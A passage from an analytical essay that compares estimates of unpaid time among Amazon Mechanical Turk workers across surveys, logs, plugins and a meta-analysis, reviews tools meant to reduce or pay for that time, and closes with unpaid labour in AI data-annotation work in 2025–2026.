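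Toxtli and colleagues offer two indirect checks. Most HITs in their data were short and a few were very long, as in earlier studies. Their median wage of $3.76 was also close to the $3.18 that Hara and colleagues had found, although the $3.18 was a median for work sessions rather than for workers. Both checks concern paid work, so neither tests whether the plugin measured unpaid activities correctly.

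### Whether a third was the minimum

Toxtli and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the amount of invisible labour. They chose to risk undercounting because they expected critics to dismiss a high estimate as the work of "exaggerated activists". The plugin probably missed some unpaid time.

The plugin timed unpaid activities only on Mechanical Turk's own pages, so it missed time spent on forums and Turkopticon, as well as the help between workers that Gray and colleagues had documented. If a worker heard about a good batch by phone and took a few seconds to accept it on Mechanical Turk, the plugin would record only those seconds.

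Scripts and other extensions caused a similar problem. The Chrome Web Store page for *MTurk Suite*, a collection of such tools, lists 10,000 users. Another extension's store listing advertised automatic collection of HITs, sound alerts, and an app in which workers could do tasks and track their earnings. Its users could search for HITs and check their payments without opening the pages that Toxtli and colleagues' plugin timed.

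The plugin also recorded nothing while a worker sat at the desk listening for an alert or watched the list of HITs without moving the mouse, although the hypervigilance category was meant to capture this kind of waiting.

Some of the recorded time may not have been necessary work. Nearly every worker visited the dashboard, and those visits averaged more than ten minutes a day. Workers probably made some of them to check that a requester had paid, but people also look at their earnings out of curiosity or for encouragement. Time in the task queue may not count as unpaid, because a worker who opens it to start the next HIT in a batch is arguably already doing the paid job.

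Toxtli and colleagues could also have overcounted unpaid time on returned HITs. For HITs that timed out, they required signs that the worker had been active. They do not describe the same check for returned HITs, or explain whether they counted only the active minutes. If they counted all the time between acceptance and return, a HIT returned after an hour would have added an hour of unpaid work even if the worker had been inactive. The same uncertainty affects Hara and colleagues' total for returned tasks.

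A lower bound on the unpaid share would count the disputed minutes as paid instead of leaving them out. If workers spent ten minutes a day reading instructions, counting that time as paid would lower the share from 33% to 30%.

If the plugin missed paid time, its estimate that 33% of working time was unpaid is too high. Toxtli and colleagues do not explain how they timed the parts of a survey that workers completed on an outside website. If the plugin missed 20 paid minutes a day, the real unpaid share was 28%. If it instead missed 20 minutes of waiting and reading forums, the share was 44%. Workers probably did more than 33 minutes of unpaid work a day, because much of it took place away from Mechanical Turk's pages, but the unpaid share of their working time could still have been lower than 33%.

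## How far the estimates agree, and how accurate they are

The survey, the log and the plugin each produced a figure close to one third. Berg and colleagues reported unpaid time equal to a third of paid time. Hara and colleagues found that returned tasks made up 32% of the task hours they counted, and Toxtli and colleagues put the unpaid share at 33%. These figures are fractions of different totals, and the estimates agree less closely when expressed in the same unit.

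### The estimates in one unit

If a worker does *u* unpaid minutes for every paid hour, then:

unpaid share = u ÷ (60 + u)

The ILO found 20 unpaid minutes for each paid hour, which means 25% of working time was unpaid. Toxtli and colleagues found 33 unpaid minutes and 67 paid ones, or 33% unpaid. The World Economic Forum's *Digital Labour Platforms Impact Working Conditions. Here's How* (2020) gives the ILO's result as 20 unpaid minutes "every hour", which most readers would take to mean a third of all working time.

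Hara and colleagues did not calculate an unpaid share, but their totals limit what it could be. Sessions lasted 103,030 hours with a one-minute threshold. Submitted tasks took up between 52,649 and 98,202 of those hours, depending on how the tasks overlapped. Returned tasks and short gaps took up the remaining 5% to 49%.

| Study | Workers | Period | Counted as unpaid | Unpaid share | Median wage, paid hours only | Median wage, all hours |
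|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO survey | 1,167 on two platforms | 2015 | Searching, qualification tests, forums, messages, reviews, failed tasks | 23% | US $6.00, India $2.19 | US $4.66, India $1.66 |
| ILO survey | 2,350 on five platforms | 2017 | Same | 25% | US $7.50, India $2.14 | US $5.63, India $1.67 |
| Crowd Workers log | 2,666 | 2014–2017 | Returned tasks, gaps of up to a minute | 5% to 49% | Not published | $1.99 |
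| Toxtli and colleagues' plugin | 100 | One week, 2020 or 2021 | Time on Mechanical Turk's own pages, returned and timed-out tasks | 33% | $3.76 | $2.83 |

The ILO's shares cover all the platforms in each survey, while the wages are for Mechanical Turk only. Toxtli and colleagues do not give the dates of their study, but they asked participants about Covid-19, so it took place in 2020 or 2021.

The shares are also based on different averages, because the ILO used mean hours and Toxtli and colleagues used medians. The mean times that Toxtli and colleagues report for each category of unpaid work add up to 59 minutes a day, nearly twice their median of 33. They do not report mean paid time, so the published figures are not enough to calculate a share comparable to the ILO's. That share would be 25% if participants averaged about three paid hours a day, and 33% if they averaged about two.

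### Agreement on American workers but not Indian ones

Splitting the results by country gives a closer comparison:

| Workers on Mechanical Turk | ILO survey, 2015 | ILO survey, 2017 | Plugin |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 25% | 23% |
| India | 24% | 22% | 45% |

The survey columns show how far the median wage fell when Berg and colleagues included unpaid hours. This drop is only a rough guide to the unpaid share of working time, but the 2017 mean wages fell by similar amounts, 23% for Americans and 26% for Indians. The survey and plugin estimates for American workers are therefore roughly the same, and much of the gap between 25% and 33% comes from workers outside the United States.

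Experience could explain some of the difference for India. Amazon restricted new accounts outside the United States in 2012, and two-thirds of the Indian workers in the ILO's 2017 sample had been doing online task work for more than three years. The ILO also required at least 500 completed HITs, while Toxtli and colleagues accepted anyone. Indian respondents may also have underestimated their unpaid hours. The plugin study had only 45 Indian participants, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

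The agreement on American workers is somewhat surprising, because the ILO survey used a broader definition of unpaid work that included time spent on forums and rejected tasks, which the plugin did not count. If both methods had been accurate and the workers similar, the survey should have produced a higher share of unpaid time.

### Similar totals with different contents

The log and the plugin found their unpaid time in different places. These are the shares of all the unpaid time in each study, using the published hours for the log and mean minutes for the plugin:

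| Kind of unpaid time | Log | Plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Returned tasks | 90% | 19% |
| Gaps of up to a minute between tasks | 9% | No separate figure |
| Rejected tasks with a known outcome | Under 1% | Not counted |
| Searching and watching for work | No separate figure | 47% |
| Payment checks and timed-out tasks | No separate figure | 24% |
| Messages, previews, help and logins | Not recorded | 10% |

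Returned tasks are the only large item that both studies measured, and their results differ widely. Returned tasks made up 32% of task hours in the log. In the plugin study, workers spent a median of 4.2 minutes a day on them, which would be about 6% of the time spent on returned and paid tasks together. The mean of 11.2 minutes would be 14%.

Swapping the two studies' results for returned tasks changes their unpaid shares a great deal. If Toxtli and colleagues had found as much time on returned tasks as Hara and colleagues did, their unpaid share would have been about 47%. If returned tasks in the log had taken only 6% of task time, the log's unpaid share would have been about 10%, including the short gaps.

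The figures near one third are therefore weak evidence for each other, because the log's figure covers only returned tasks, while the plugin's consists mostly of activities the log could not identify. The ILO did not ask respondents to divide their unpaid hours by activity, so its survey cannot show which breakdown is more accurate.

### Whether $3.76 matches $3.18

Toxtli and colleagues wrote that their median wage of $3.76 an hour, before counting unpaid time, "roughly coincides" with the $3.18 from the Crowd Workers log. They took this as a sign that the two plugins were roughly calibrated to each other. But the $3.18 is a median across work sessions, while their figure is a median across workers. The median worker in the log earned $2.11 an hour, calculated by the same method as the $3.18. Toxtli and colleagues' figure is 18% higher than the $3.18 but 78% higher than the $2.11, which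 is the comparable median.

Even the $2.11 wage isn't fully comparable with the $3.76 one, because only the $2.11 includes time on returned tasks. The two wages that include unpaid time, $2.83 from the plugin and $1.99 from the log, are a better comparison. The plugin's figure is 42% higher, although other things being equal it should have been lower, because Toxtli and colleagues counted more kinds of unpaid work.

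The studies also differed in what they counted as pay and working time. Toxtli and colleagues included bonuses, which the log probably lacked. They left out breaks and time spent reading instructions, while Hara and colleagues counted that reading and any idle time while a task was open. A worker who made $4.20 in 67 minutes would earn $3.76 an hour, but only $3.27 if another ten minutes of reading counted. The studies also covered different workers and were several years apart.

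The method behind the $3.76 is also uncertain. Toxtli and colleagues say they calculated wages much like Hara and colleagues and *Becoming the Super Turker* (2020), which tested whether novices could earn more by copying a strategy of high earners. But those two methods differ considerably. Hara and colleagues grouped tasks into one session if they were up to a minute apart, while *Becoming the Super Turker* allowed gaps of up to 12 minutes, on the grounds that employers in ordinary industries must pay for breaks.

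Suppose a worker does a five-minute HIT, searches for ten minutes and does another five-minute HIT. Working time is ten minutes with a one-minute limit and 20 minutes, including the search, with a 12-minute limit. If Toxtli and colleagues used the longer limit and then added the ten minutes of searching as unpaid time, they would have counted 30 minutes of work in a 20-minute period.

They do not report which limit they used. The longer one could help explain why the published wage is so much lower than $7.23 an hour, which is median daily earnings divided by median paid time. If they used the longer limit, the $3.76 would already account for some unpaid time, and the $2.83 would be too low. Only the original records could confirm this.

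### A meta-analysis of 22 studies

A 2022 meta-analysis pooled a much wider range of wage estimates. The researchers screened 856 publications and kept 22 studies, with 105 average wages from 22 platforms. The wages dated from 2009 to 2020 and were based on 76,765 data points, each a survey response or a wage recorded by software. The researchers converted all the wages to 2021 US dollars and compared those that accounted for unpaid time with those that did not.

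For short tasks like those on Mechanical Turk, the average wage was as high as $5.55 an hour when unpaid time was left out and as low as $3.78 when it was counted. Part of that difference comes from weighting the studies in two ways. With the same weighting, wages that accounted for unpaid time were 23% to 26% lower, and the researchers concluded that about this share of the work was unpaid.

The meta-analysis's estimate is very close to the ILO's 25%, but it is not independent evidence, because the pooled data include the ILO's survey and the Crowd Workers log. The meta-analysis is more useful as a summary of earlier findings than as a test of their accuracy.

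Its comparison also mixes the effect of unpaid time with other differences between the studies. The results for online freelancers, who do longer jobs such as programming and design, show how large those differences can be. Their wages averaged $20.88 an hour in studies that left out unpaid time and $4.87, or 77% less, in studies that counted it. If unpaid time explained the whole gap, freelancers would have spent more than three-quarters of their working time unpaid, but the researchers cite an estimate of 38%. Most of the gap probably arose because the studies covered different freelancers, and the same problem could affect the smaller gap for short tasks.

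The researchers name reasons why wages differed between studies, including workers' skills, age, gender and country, and the number of available workers relative to tasks. About two-thirds of the wages were for American workers, so the averages are a poor guide to pay in other countries.

Another problem is that they assumed a survey's wages included unpaid time unless the survey explicitly excluded it. Workers asked for their hourly pay might think only of paid tasks, which would make the wages that supposedly include unpaid time too high and the estimated effect too small. But surveys also produced lower wages than software did, whatever the reason. Because this assumption put more surveys in the group that accounted for unpaid time, the difference could instead make the effect look too large.

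One of the two weightings is also questionable. It weighted each average wage by the inverse of the variance in wages among workers. Meta-analyses normally use the variance of the average itself, which shrinks as the sample grows. The standard deviation of workers' wages in the Crowd Workers log was about $25, so a survey with a standard deviation of $5 would count 25 times as much as the log, even if it covered far fewer people. This weighting favours groups whose wages are all low, because low wages cannot vary by many dollars, and it always produced lower averages.

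The researchers suggested reducing hourly wages calculated from paid time alone by 20% to 33%, based on other researchers' view that a third to a half of working time was unpaid. If those are fractions of all working time, the reduction should be 33% to 50%. If they are fractions of paid time, it should be 25% to 33%, which is closer to the suggested range.

The ILO's 2017 results provide a rough test of the correction. It lowers the American median on Mechanical Turk from $7.50 to between $5.00 and $6.00, and the ILO's actual figure was $5.63. On Microworkers, it lowers $1.60 to between $1.07 and $1.28, but the actual figure was $1.01. The correction is a reasonable rule of thumb for a large group when nothing better is available, but a bad way to estimate one person's wage, because the plugin study found large differences between groups of workers.

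### Errors that raise or lower the unpaid share

The main known errors fall into three groups, according to their effect on the estimated unpaid share:

| Effect | ILO surveys | Crowd Workers log | Plugin study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | No beginners on Mechanical Turk; waiting time not among the examples | No previews; almost no long searches | No forums, phone calls or motionless waiting; rejected tasks probably treated as paid |
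| Too high | Many survey-takers, who may search more often | Idle and overlapping time on returned tasks | No time for reading instructions; possible gaps in paid time on outside websites |
| Either | Memory; volunteer sample | Volunteer sample; effects of seeing hourly pay | Volunteer sample; effects of seeing one's own time; multitasking |

Multitasking can make the estimated share of unpaid time too high or too low. Suppose a worker has three HITs open for the same 30 minutes, submits two and returns one. The interval method counts 90 minutes, of which 30 are unpaid, or 33%. The true share is 7% if the worker spent two minutes on the returned HIT, and 67% if they spent 20.

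Both plugins also gave workers information that could change their behavior. A Crowd Workers user who saw that a HIT paid $2 an hour might return it, adding to unpaid time, or might not accept it in the first place and so have fewer HITs to return. Toxtli and colleagues' graphs could have reduced unpaid time, or added to it if participants visited more pages to see what the plugin would record.

Small samples add uncertainty that the published figures do not show. For a median based on 100 workers, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about the 40th-ranked worker to the 61st. Toxtli and colleagues had the data to calculate an interval for the 33% but did not report one. An interval would still not account for the risk that people who volunteer for such a study work differently from those who don't.

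Adding missed time on forums or outside surveys would lower the effective hourly wage of $2.83, while removing any double-counted searches would raise it. In the log, idle time made wage estimates too low and missing searches made them too high, so the net error could be in either direction.

### The missing check against an independent record

Nobody appears to have tested any of these estimates against an independent record of the same working hours. For paid time, Saito and colleagues came closest by asking workers which timer was accurate right after each HIT. For unpaid time, the only direct check was that Toxtli and colleagues' participants gave the plugin a general rating at the end of the week.

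A better test would have needed only a few dozen workers to record their screens for a day or two while the plugin ran. Two people who had not seen the plugin's data could then have labelled each minute as paid work, unpaid work or neither. Researchers would have had to compare these labels with the plugin's records minute by minute, because errors can cancel out in a total. A plugin that counted ten minutes of idle browsing as unpaid work and missed ten minutes of unpaid work on a forum would still report the right amount of unpaid time.

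Screen recordings would have shown when workers read forums, did surveys on outside websites or left a returned HIT open while doing something else. They would not have captured someone cooking while listening for an alert, which workers could have recorded in a time diary. Toxtli and colleagues point to a precedent in housework, which labour statisticians agreed in 2013 to start including in official surveys of work.

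Privacy may be one reason nobody did this, since a screen recording would reveal far more than the keystrokes and mouse movements that Hara and colleagues chose not to collect.

The meta-analysis proposed a simpler experiment: track workers' wages with a plugin, then ask the same workers what they had earned. Toxtli and colleagues could have run a similar test for unpaid time, because they had both workers' guesses and the plugin's records. But their comparison of the two appears to contain an error, and it can't be used without the original data.

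Mechanical Turk has closed and workers can no longer submit HITs, so nobody can rerun the plugin or record a normal working day on the platform. Amazon is keeping transaction histories available until 28 January 2027, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). These could help check what workers earned, but not how long they spent searching. Amazon's servers handled every search, preview and return on the site, but none of these studies used Amazon's records of that activity.

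A researcher with the full Crowd Workers log could still count the hours when a worker had only returned tasks open, which would replace the range of 5% to 49% with a single figure. They could also remove the longest returned tasks, as Hara and colleagues did for submitted ones, and calculate each worker's wage with and without the remaining returned tasks. With Toxtli and colleagues' daily records, they could calculate mean paid time and check whether the $3.76 already includes gaps between tasks. Nobody appears to have published such a reanalysis or a replication of the plugin study, even in 2025 or 2026.

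Toxtli and colleagues say that adapting their plugin to another platform would mainly require changing the list that matches web pages to activities. Researchers could then test it there against screen recordings to see how well it times mouse activity and returned tasks in general. However, the amount of unpaid work it missed on Mechanical Turk also depended on that site's pages and on the forums and scripts its workers used.

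## Tests of tools and payment methods meant to reduce or pay for unpaid time

Some researchers tried to reduce unpaid time on Mechanical Turk or get requesters to pay for it. They gave workers better information about requesters, topped up low pay after a task, or paid workers to wait. Most of their tests measured something related to unpaid time, such as hourly pay or how quickly workers answered an alert, rather than unpaid time itself.

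### Rating requesters

According to Communications of the ACM, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman created Turkopticon, a browser extension for rating requesters that came out in February 2009. Workers scored requesters from one to five on pay, promptness, communication and fairness in accepting work, and could add comments. In *Turkopticon* (2013), Irani and Silberman presented it as an activist system that let workers publicise and evaluate their relationships with employers.

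Reviews took unpaid time to write but could save more. A worker who lost 20 minutes to an unfair rejection might spend two more writing a review, which would save time overall if it kept even one other worker from losing the same 20 minutes.

By September 2013, 21,160 people had registered on Turkopticon, according to a document by its makers that IG Metall published. The makers did not know how many of those people used the site, and the figure does not measure time saved. They had hoped Amazon would respond by building its own rating system, which could have shown each requester's actual rejection rate. Amazon instead left the problem to "the community", although it began giving workers some more information about the market in July 2019.

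Running a public rating system also created problems. In *Operating an employer reputation system*, a review of the years 2008 to 2015, Silberman and Irani discuss harassment and requesters who reviewed themselves. In *Turkopticon*, a later history of the project, Irani describes its move from software to organising workers.

### Teaching newcomers a high earner's rule

Workers needed more than the tools to earn well. *Becoming the Super Turker* reports a trial of 100 newcomers, all of whom said they used both Turkopticon and TurkerView, a similar commercial tool that also estimated the hourly pay requesters offered. The researchers tested whether the newcomers would earn more if they knew how experienced workers used these ratings.

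They first surveyed workers who had completed more than 10,000 HITs and earned more than the US minimum wage. From 68 usable answers, they extracted the steps that many workers had in common and averaged the minimum scores workers would accept. This gave a simple rule:

1. Work only for requesters who pay more than $8.29 an hour, according to TurkerView.
2. If TurkerView has no figure, require a fairness score above 3.69 on Turkopticon.
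3. If neither site has data, require a reward above 23 cents.

The last step excludes some good work. One experienced worker objected that it could rule out an excellent batch of one-click HITs at five cents each.

The trial ran for 12 days in October 2018. The researchers randomly assigned 50 newcomers to each group and let everyone work as usual for six days. They then taught one group the rule and paid its members ten cents each time they followed it. They left these bonuses out of the wage calculations, which gave the following hourly wages:

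| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the rule | $2.16 | $1.93 | $1.95 | $2.20 |
| Not taught | $1.55 | $1.19 | $3.00 | $1.17 |

The groups' wages changed by significantly different amounts (p = 0.006), but only because wages fell in the group that had not learned the rule. Wages in the other group did not change significantly (p = 1.00). The researchers suspected that fewer HITs were available in the second week, because the average search time rose from 158 to 262 seconds. If so, the rule kept newcomers' wages from falling when HITs were scarcer.

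The evidence even for this is weak, because the researchers analysed only about a third of the participants. Before the second stage, 32 people in the untaught group and 19 in the taught group removed the plugin. The researchers then excluded seven untaught workers who already followed the rule and 12 taught workers who never did. Some of those 12 may have lacked the qualifications for better HITs, so excluding them could have made the rule look more useful than it was. These exclusions should leave 19 taught workers, but the researchers report 21.

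Comparing individual HITs gives a clearer picture of how searching affected pay:

| HITs | Median search | Median hourly pay, task time only | Median hourly pay, including search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the rule | 61 seconds | $7.04 | $4.12 |
| Did not meet it | 9 seconds | $3.27 | $2.13 |

HITs that met the rule took longer to find but paid almost twice as much, even after counting search time. The search times are approximate because they included time when a worker had accepted a HIT but not submitted it. The comparison also does not show that any worker could have switched to the better-paid HITs, since some may have required qualifications the plugin did not record.

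Missing ratings were a smaller problem than the researchers suggest. They write that the tools had no information on 36% of the requesters in the trial, but 36% is the share missing from TurkerView. Only 318 of the 1,394 requesters, or 23%, were missing from both sites, and they accounted for about 10% of the HITs that participants submitted.

### Whether tools shorten everyone's search

A tool can help the people who use it without reducing unpaid time across the market. Suppose ten workers each work ten hours, and the market offers ten hours of work at $9 an hour and 90 hours at $3. If they share the $9 work equally, each earns $3.60 an hour. If one worker has a tool that finds all the $9 work first, that worker earns $9 an hour and the other nine earn $3. Once all ten have the tool, they average $3.60 again.

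A trial that gave the tool to one worker would show a gain of $5.40 an hour, even though the total paid to workers had not changed. The trial of the high earners' rule could not have detected this effect, because its 100 participants were a tiny part of a market that, by estimates Du and Lease cite, had more than 100,000 active workers. Workers on the forum they studied knew they were competing with each other. One asked journalists to stop publicising Mechanical Turk because work was limited and more workers would mean "less money for us".

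Some information helps all workers. If a rating keeps workers away from a requester who rejects good work, they avoid losing time to unpaid work without shifting that loss to others. Ratings could also raise pay if requesters with bad scores struggled to get their HITs done and had to offer more. Alerts and automatic collection of HITs are more likely to help one worker by disadvantaging another, because they mainly affect who gets a good HIT first. Hanrahan and colleagues' TurkBench (2015), designed to give workers a clearer view of the market, could have had either effect, depending on whether it spread workers across the available HITs or sent them all to the same ones.

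In the plugin study by Toxtli and colleagues, tool users spent a slightly smaller share of their working time unpaid than other workers did, but the study did not measure how their choices affected anyone else. *Becoming the Super Turker* warns that price could add to the inequality between workers, because only those who could afford commercial tools could follow a strategy that relied on them.

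### Topping up pay after the task

Requesters could raise pay without making workers compete for better HITs, but many did not know how long their tasks took. Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein (2019), in *Fair Work*, offered them a script that asked workers for the time and paid a bonus if the reward was too low. A requester added one line of code to a HIT, and each worker who did it reported how long it had taken. The script used the median report to calculate the bonus:

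bonus per HIT = target hourly wage × median reported time in hours − reward

If the reward already met the target, there was no bonus. In a sample email to a requester, a HIT paid 50 cents and took a median of two and a half minutes, which works out to $12 an hour. Meeting the target of $15 an hour would require 62.5 cents, so the bonus would be 12.5 cents.

Every worker who completed the HIT received a bonus based on the same median, so a slower worker could still earn less than $15 an hour. For the HIT in the email, a worker who took five minutes would earn $7.50 an hour, and one who took 75 seconds would earn $30.

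Using the median also made lying less worthwhile, because the median would barely move if one worker out of 28 claimed that a short HIT had taken an hour. Requesters had 12 hours to check the reports. If they thought a report was wrong, they could freeze the worker's payment, which also removed the report from the calculation. Whiting and colleagues acknowledged that workers might agree to exaggerate their times and that requesters might freeze payments for honest reports to save money. They left a procedure for resolving such disputes to future work.

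The researchers tested the script by asking requesters to price 19 of their old HITs at $15 an hour, then running each HIT at least 100 times. Based on the times workers reported, the requesters missed the target by an average of $7.50 an hour. Some requesters said they often set prices by timing themselves or their friends, who may work much faster than someone new to the task.

This result depends on whether workers reported their times honestly, so Whiting and colleagues also ran a timer on the task page. The reported times mostly matched the timer, which is encouraging because workers stood to gain from reporting longer times. However, the test covered few HITs and workers, and it gave workers little time to learn how to exploit the system. The researchers also note possible errors in the timer.

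Fair Work paid for time spent on a task but not for time spent finding it. If a quarter of someone's working time was unpaid, $15 per hour of task time would come to $11.25 per hour overall. A requester could set a higher target to allow for searching, but the script could not measure how long workers had searched. Only workers who completed a HIT received the bonus, so those who returned it or ran out of time got nothing. Filling in the time report also added a little work to each HIT.

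### Paying workers to wait

Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues (2011) paid Mechanical Turk workers for some of their waiting time in order to get faster answers. Their camera app, described in *Crowds in Two Seconds*, asked workers to choose the best frame from a short video while the photographer was still looking at the screen. Waiting for workers to find the HIT would have taken too long, so the researchers recruited them in advance and offered a little extra for staying ready, an arrangement they called a retainer.

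A worker accepted the HIT, left its browser tab open and was free to do other work. When a video arrived, a pop-up and a chime alerted the worker to return. The researchers usually raised the reward by half a cent to one cent for each minute of expected waiting.

They tested the method with a simpler task, which was to click on all the verbs in a paragraph. Each worker knew the longest possible wait, but the alert came at a random moment within it:

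| Longest wait | Reward for waiting and task | Median response | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2 cents | 1.8 seconds | 87% |
| 1 minute | 3 cents | 1.8 seconds | 87% |
| 2 minutes | 4 cents | 1.9 seconds | 83% |
| 5 minutes | 7 cents | 2.2 seconds | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 12 cents | 3.3 seconds | 66% |
| 30 minutes | 32 cents | 10.3 seconds | 49% |

In a second experiment, a three-cent bonus for responding within two seconds cut the median response time for a ten-minute retainer from 3.0 to 1.7 seconds. It also raised the completion rate from 77% to 86%.

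The retainer method was cheap because it paid workers only half a cent a minute, or 30 cents an hour, to wait. The researchers calculated that a requester who wanted five workers within three seconds should keep eight waiting, which would cost $2.40 an hour. Paying all eight the federal minimum wage of $7.25 would cost $58 an hour. Thirty cents an hour may be fair if the worker can earn a normal wage from other HITs at the same time, but it is too little for an hour spent only waiting.

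Workers who missed the alert and never submitted the HIT earned nothing, because the money for waiting was part of the HIT's reward. With a maximum wait of 30 minutes, this happened about half the time. Some of these workers may have left soon after accepting, but others could have spent 20 minutes near the computer and stepped away just before the alert.

Bernstein, Karger and colleagues (2012), in *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing*, later worked out how many people a requester needed to keep waiting. Their model assumes that each arriving task takes one worker from the pool and that the system immediately starts recruiting a replacement. If ρ is the average number of tasks that arrive in the time it takes to recruit one worker, and c is the size of the pool, the chance that a task finds the pool empty is:

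π(c) = (ρᶜ ÷ c!) ÷ (1 + ρ + ρ²/2! + … + ρᶜ/c!)

For example, if ρ is 0.5, a pool of two workers would be empty for about 8% of tasks, and a pool of three for about 1%. A requester who wanted to keep this below 5% would need three workers. On average, about two and a half of them would be waiting, which would cost a total of about 75 cents an hour at the half-cent rate.

Sharing one pool reduces the number of spare workers needed, because requesters are rarely busy at the same moments. In the model, the number of spare workers grows with the square root of the number of requesters. Nine requesters who would each need three spare workers separately, or 27 in total, would need about nine together. A platform could use the savings to pay more for each hour of waiting, although this does not follow from the model.

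The 2012 paper also describes Mechanical Turk as a large retainer system with "zero retainer wage", in which workers came back on their own initiative instead of responding to a call. The researchers proposed letting workers subscribe to kinds of tasks they liked, so that the platform would offer them work and they would not have to search. This could have reduced unpaid searching and paid for some of the waiting, but the researchers did not test its effect on workers' hours or wages.

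Other parts of the proposal could have made waiting more demanding. The platform would record how fast and how often each worker answered alerts, and requesters would prefer the fastest. A worker who did not respond within a set time, such as five seconds, would lose the task and receive no pay. Someone on retainer would have a strong reason to stay at the keyboard, even though the low rate for waiting is based on the assumption that they are free to do other things.

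### Interruptions and discouragement

Retainers and alerts for new HITs both reduce searching by interrupting whatever the worker is doing. Williams and colleagues found that full-time workers' tools already encouraged switching between tasks. Interruptions can use up paid time, because a worker who leaves a half-finished HIT to answer an alert has to find their place again, while the first HIT's deadline gets closer. A study that counted only minutes spent on search pages would measure the time saved without subtracting this lost time.

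Tools that measure unpaid time may also discourage the people they are meant to help. For *Designing Sousveillance Tools for Gig Workers*, De Los Santos, Do and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who found work on Upwork, a freelancing platform. Sousveillance means monitoring those in power, and the paper uses the term for any data that workers collect about clients or platforms. The researchers showed participants mock-ups of three tools. One displayed their earnings and unpaid hours and showed when they had made less than the minimum wage.

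One participant expected to get "depressed seeing how much unpaid work I do". Another said the tool could feel "hopeless" and "condescending", because well-paid work was hard to find. They had seen only a picture of the tool, and Upwork's jobs are longer than HITs. But the objection makes sense for workers who cannot act on the information. Workers can avoid a requester's HITs if they learn that those HITs pay $2 an hour, but they may have no better option if they learn that a third of every week is unpaid.

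De Los Santos and colleagues recommend that such tools focus on what workers can control and leave out matters such as low wages. That might spare workers some distress, but it would also remove the figures they need to argue for higher pay. A tool could instead hide the unpaid total unless the worker asks for it, and still add it to a group's figures with the worker's consent. The researchers also want tools that help workers organise strikes and other collective action, and suggest measuring the value of the work for this purpose.

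### Who holds the records

Proving that work went unpaid requires much the same data that a client would want for monitoring a worker. De Los Santos and colleagues list screen recorders, mouse trackers and keystroke recorders among the tools that clients and platforms already use. If a log showed 40 minutes of searching and ten minutes without mouse movement, a worker could use it to claim payment for the search, but the client could also use it to dispute the ten minutes.

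Several participants had used time trackers because clients demanded it, and many wanted to use such tools for their own benefit. They also saw risks in collecting data about clients. Some had signed confidentiality agreements, others thought clients would see the data collection as a sign of mistrust, and two feared being blamed if a client's information leaked.

Fair Work gave requesters information about individual workers. Its sample email listed each worker's ID and median reported time next to a link for freezing that worker's payment. A requester needed some of this detail to check for false reports, but could also have used it to identify slow workers and keep them out of later HITs. Sending only the median for the whole group would have prevented that, but would also have made individual false reports harder to find.

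Research plugins carried a similar risk, and their descriptions did not always make clear what they stored. *Becoming the Super Turker* lists worker IDs among the data its plugin collected, along with daily earnings, approval rates and installed extensions, but says in the next paragraph that the plugin did not record worker IDs, to protect privacy. Participants could not have known from this whether the researchers could link earnings to individual accounts.

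De Los Santos and colleagues favour tools that workers own. Ownership would let workers decide what to share, but clients could still make access to the records a condition of the job, as some already do with time trackers. A safer design would keep the detailed log on the worker's computer and share only totals, such as hours and earnings for the week. However, the totals would be harder for outsiders to check, which matters if workers want to use them in a pay dispute.

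Keeping such records also takes time. Participants in the Upwork study worried that monitoring clients would add to the work of applying for jobs and sending updates. A timer that workers start and stop themselves collects the smallest amount of private information, but Saito and colleagues found that workers almost never stopped theirs before submitting a HIT. Automatic recording avoids that work and captures more of the unpaid time, but it also monitors more of what the worker does.

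## Unpaid time in AI data work in 2025 and 2026

By the time Mechanical Turk closed, AI developers were buying much of their training data from companies that recruit people for particular projects. TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk, which let humans beat AI* names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among Mechanical Turk's newer competitors. Others include Mindrift and Surge AI, which runs the DataAnnotation platform. Many of these projects pay by the hour instead of a few cents per task, but workers say much of their time is still unpaid.

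The tasks have become longer because developers now want different data. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that a computer can automatically check whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI companies therefore pay professionals to write detailed criteria for judging such work. Katya, a former content marketer, joined a Mercor project where several hundred people wrote questions that chatbot users might ask, ideal answers, and lists of what made each answer ideal. Each task took hours, whereas most HITs in the study by Toxtli and colleagues took less than a minute.

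Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for civil rights lawyers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, which once specialised in research studies.

Many data workers earn far less. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that Mercor ended a Meta project that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak, then offered contractors a new one at $16 an hour, $5 less than before. Mercor called the information inaccurate but declined to say what was wrong. Some platforms do not pay by the hour. Mindrift pays for each task a worker completes accurately, much as Mechanical Turk's requesters did.

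### Why an hourly rate does not cover every hour

Unpaid time can begin before a worker has a contract. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer describes filling out ten job applications and spending 20 unpaid hours on tests before getting a first contract as an AI trainer in September 2025.

How much such tests lower the effective hourly wage depends on how much paid work follows. Suppose a worker spends 20 unpaid hours on tests and then earns $50 an hour:

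| Paid hours that follow | Unpaid share | Effective hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | $25.00 |
| 200 | 9% | $45.45 |

Workers cannot easily predict which case will apply to them. Mercor paused Katya's project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. It made its next offer on a Sunday evening, asking her to sign a contract and join an onboarding call 45 minutes later. She accepted because the first job had ended so suddenly, and worked until she had to sleep.

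People who fail the tests, or pass and get no work, are paid for none of their time. Joan Kinyua, a Kenyan who has worked for more than 20 data-work companies, told reporters for Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) that perhaps 30 of a group of 100 trainees would get the chance to work. If each trainee spent ten unpaid hours preparing, the total would be 1,000 hours, but a survey of the 30 who got work would record only 300 hours.

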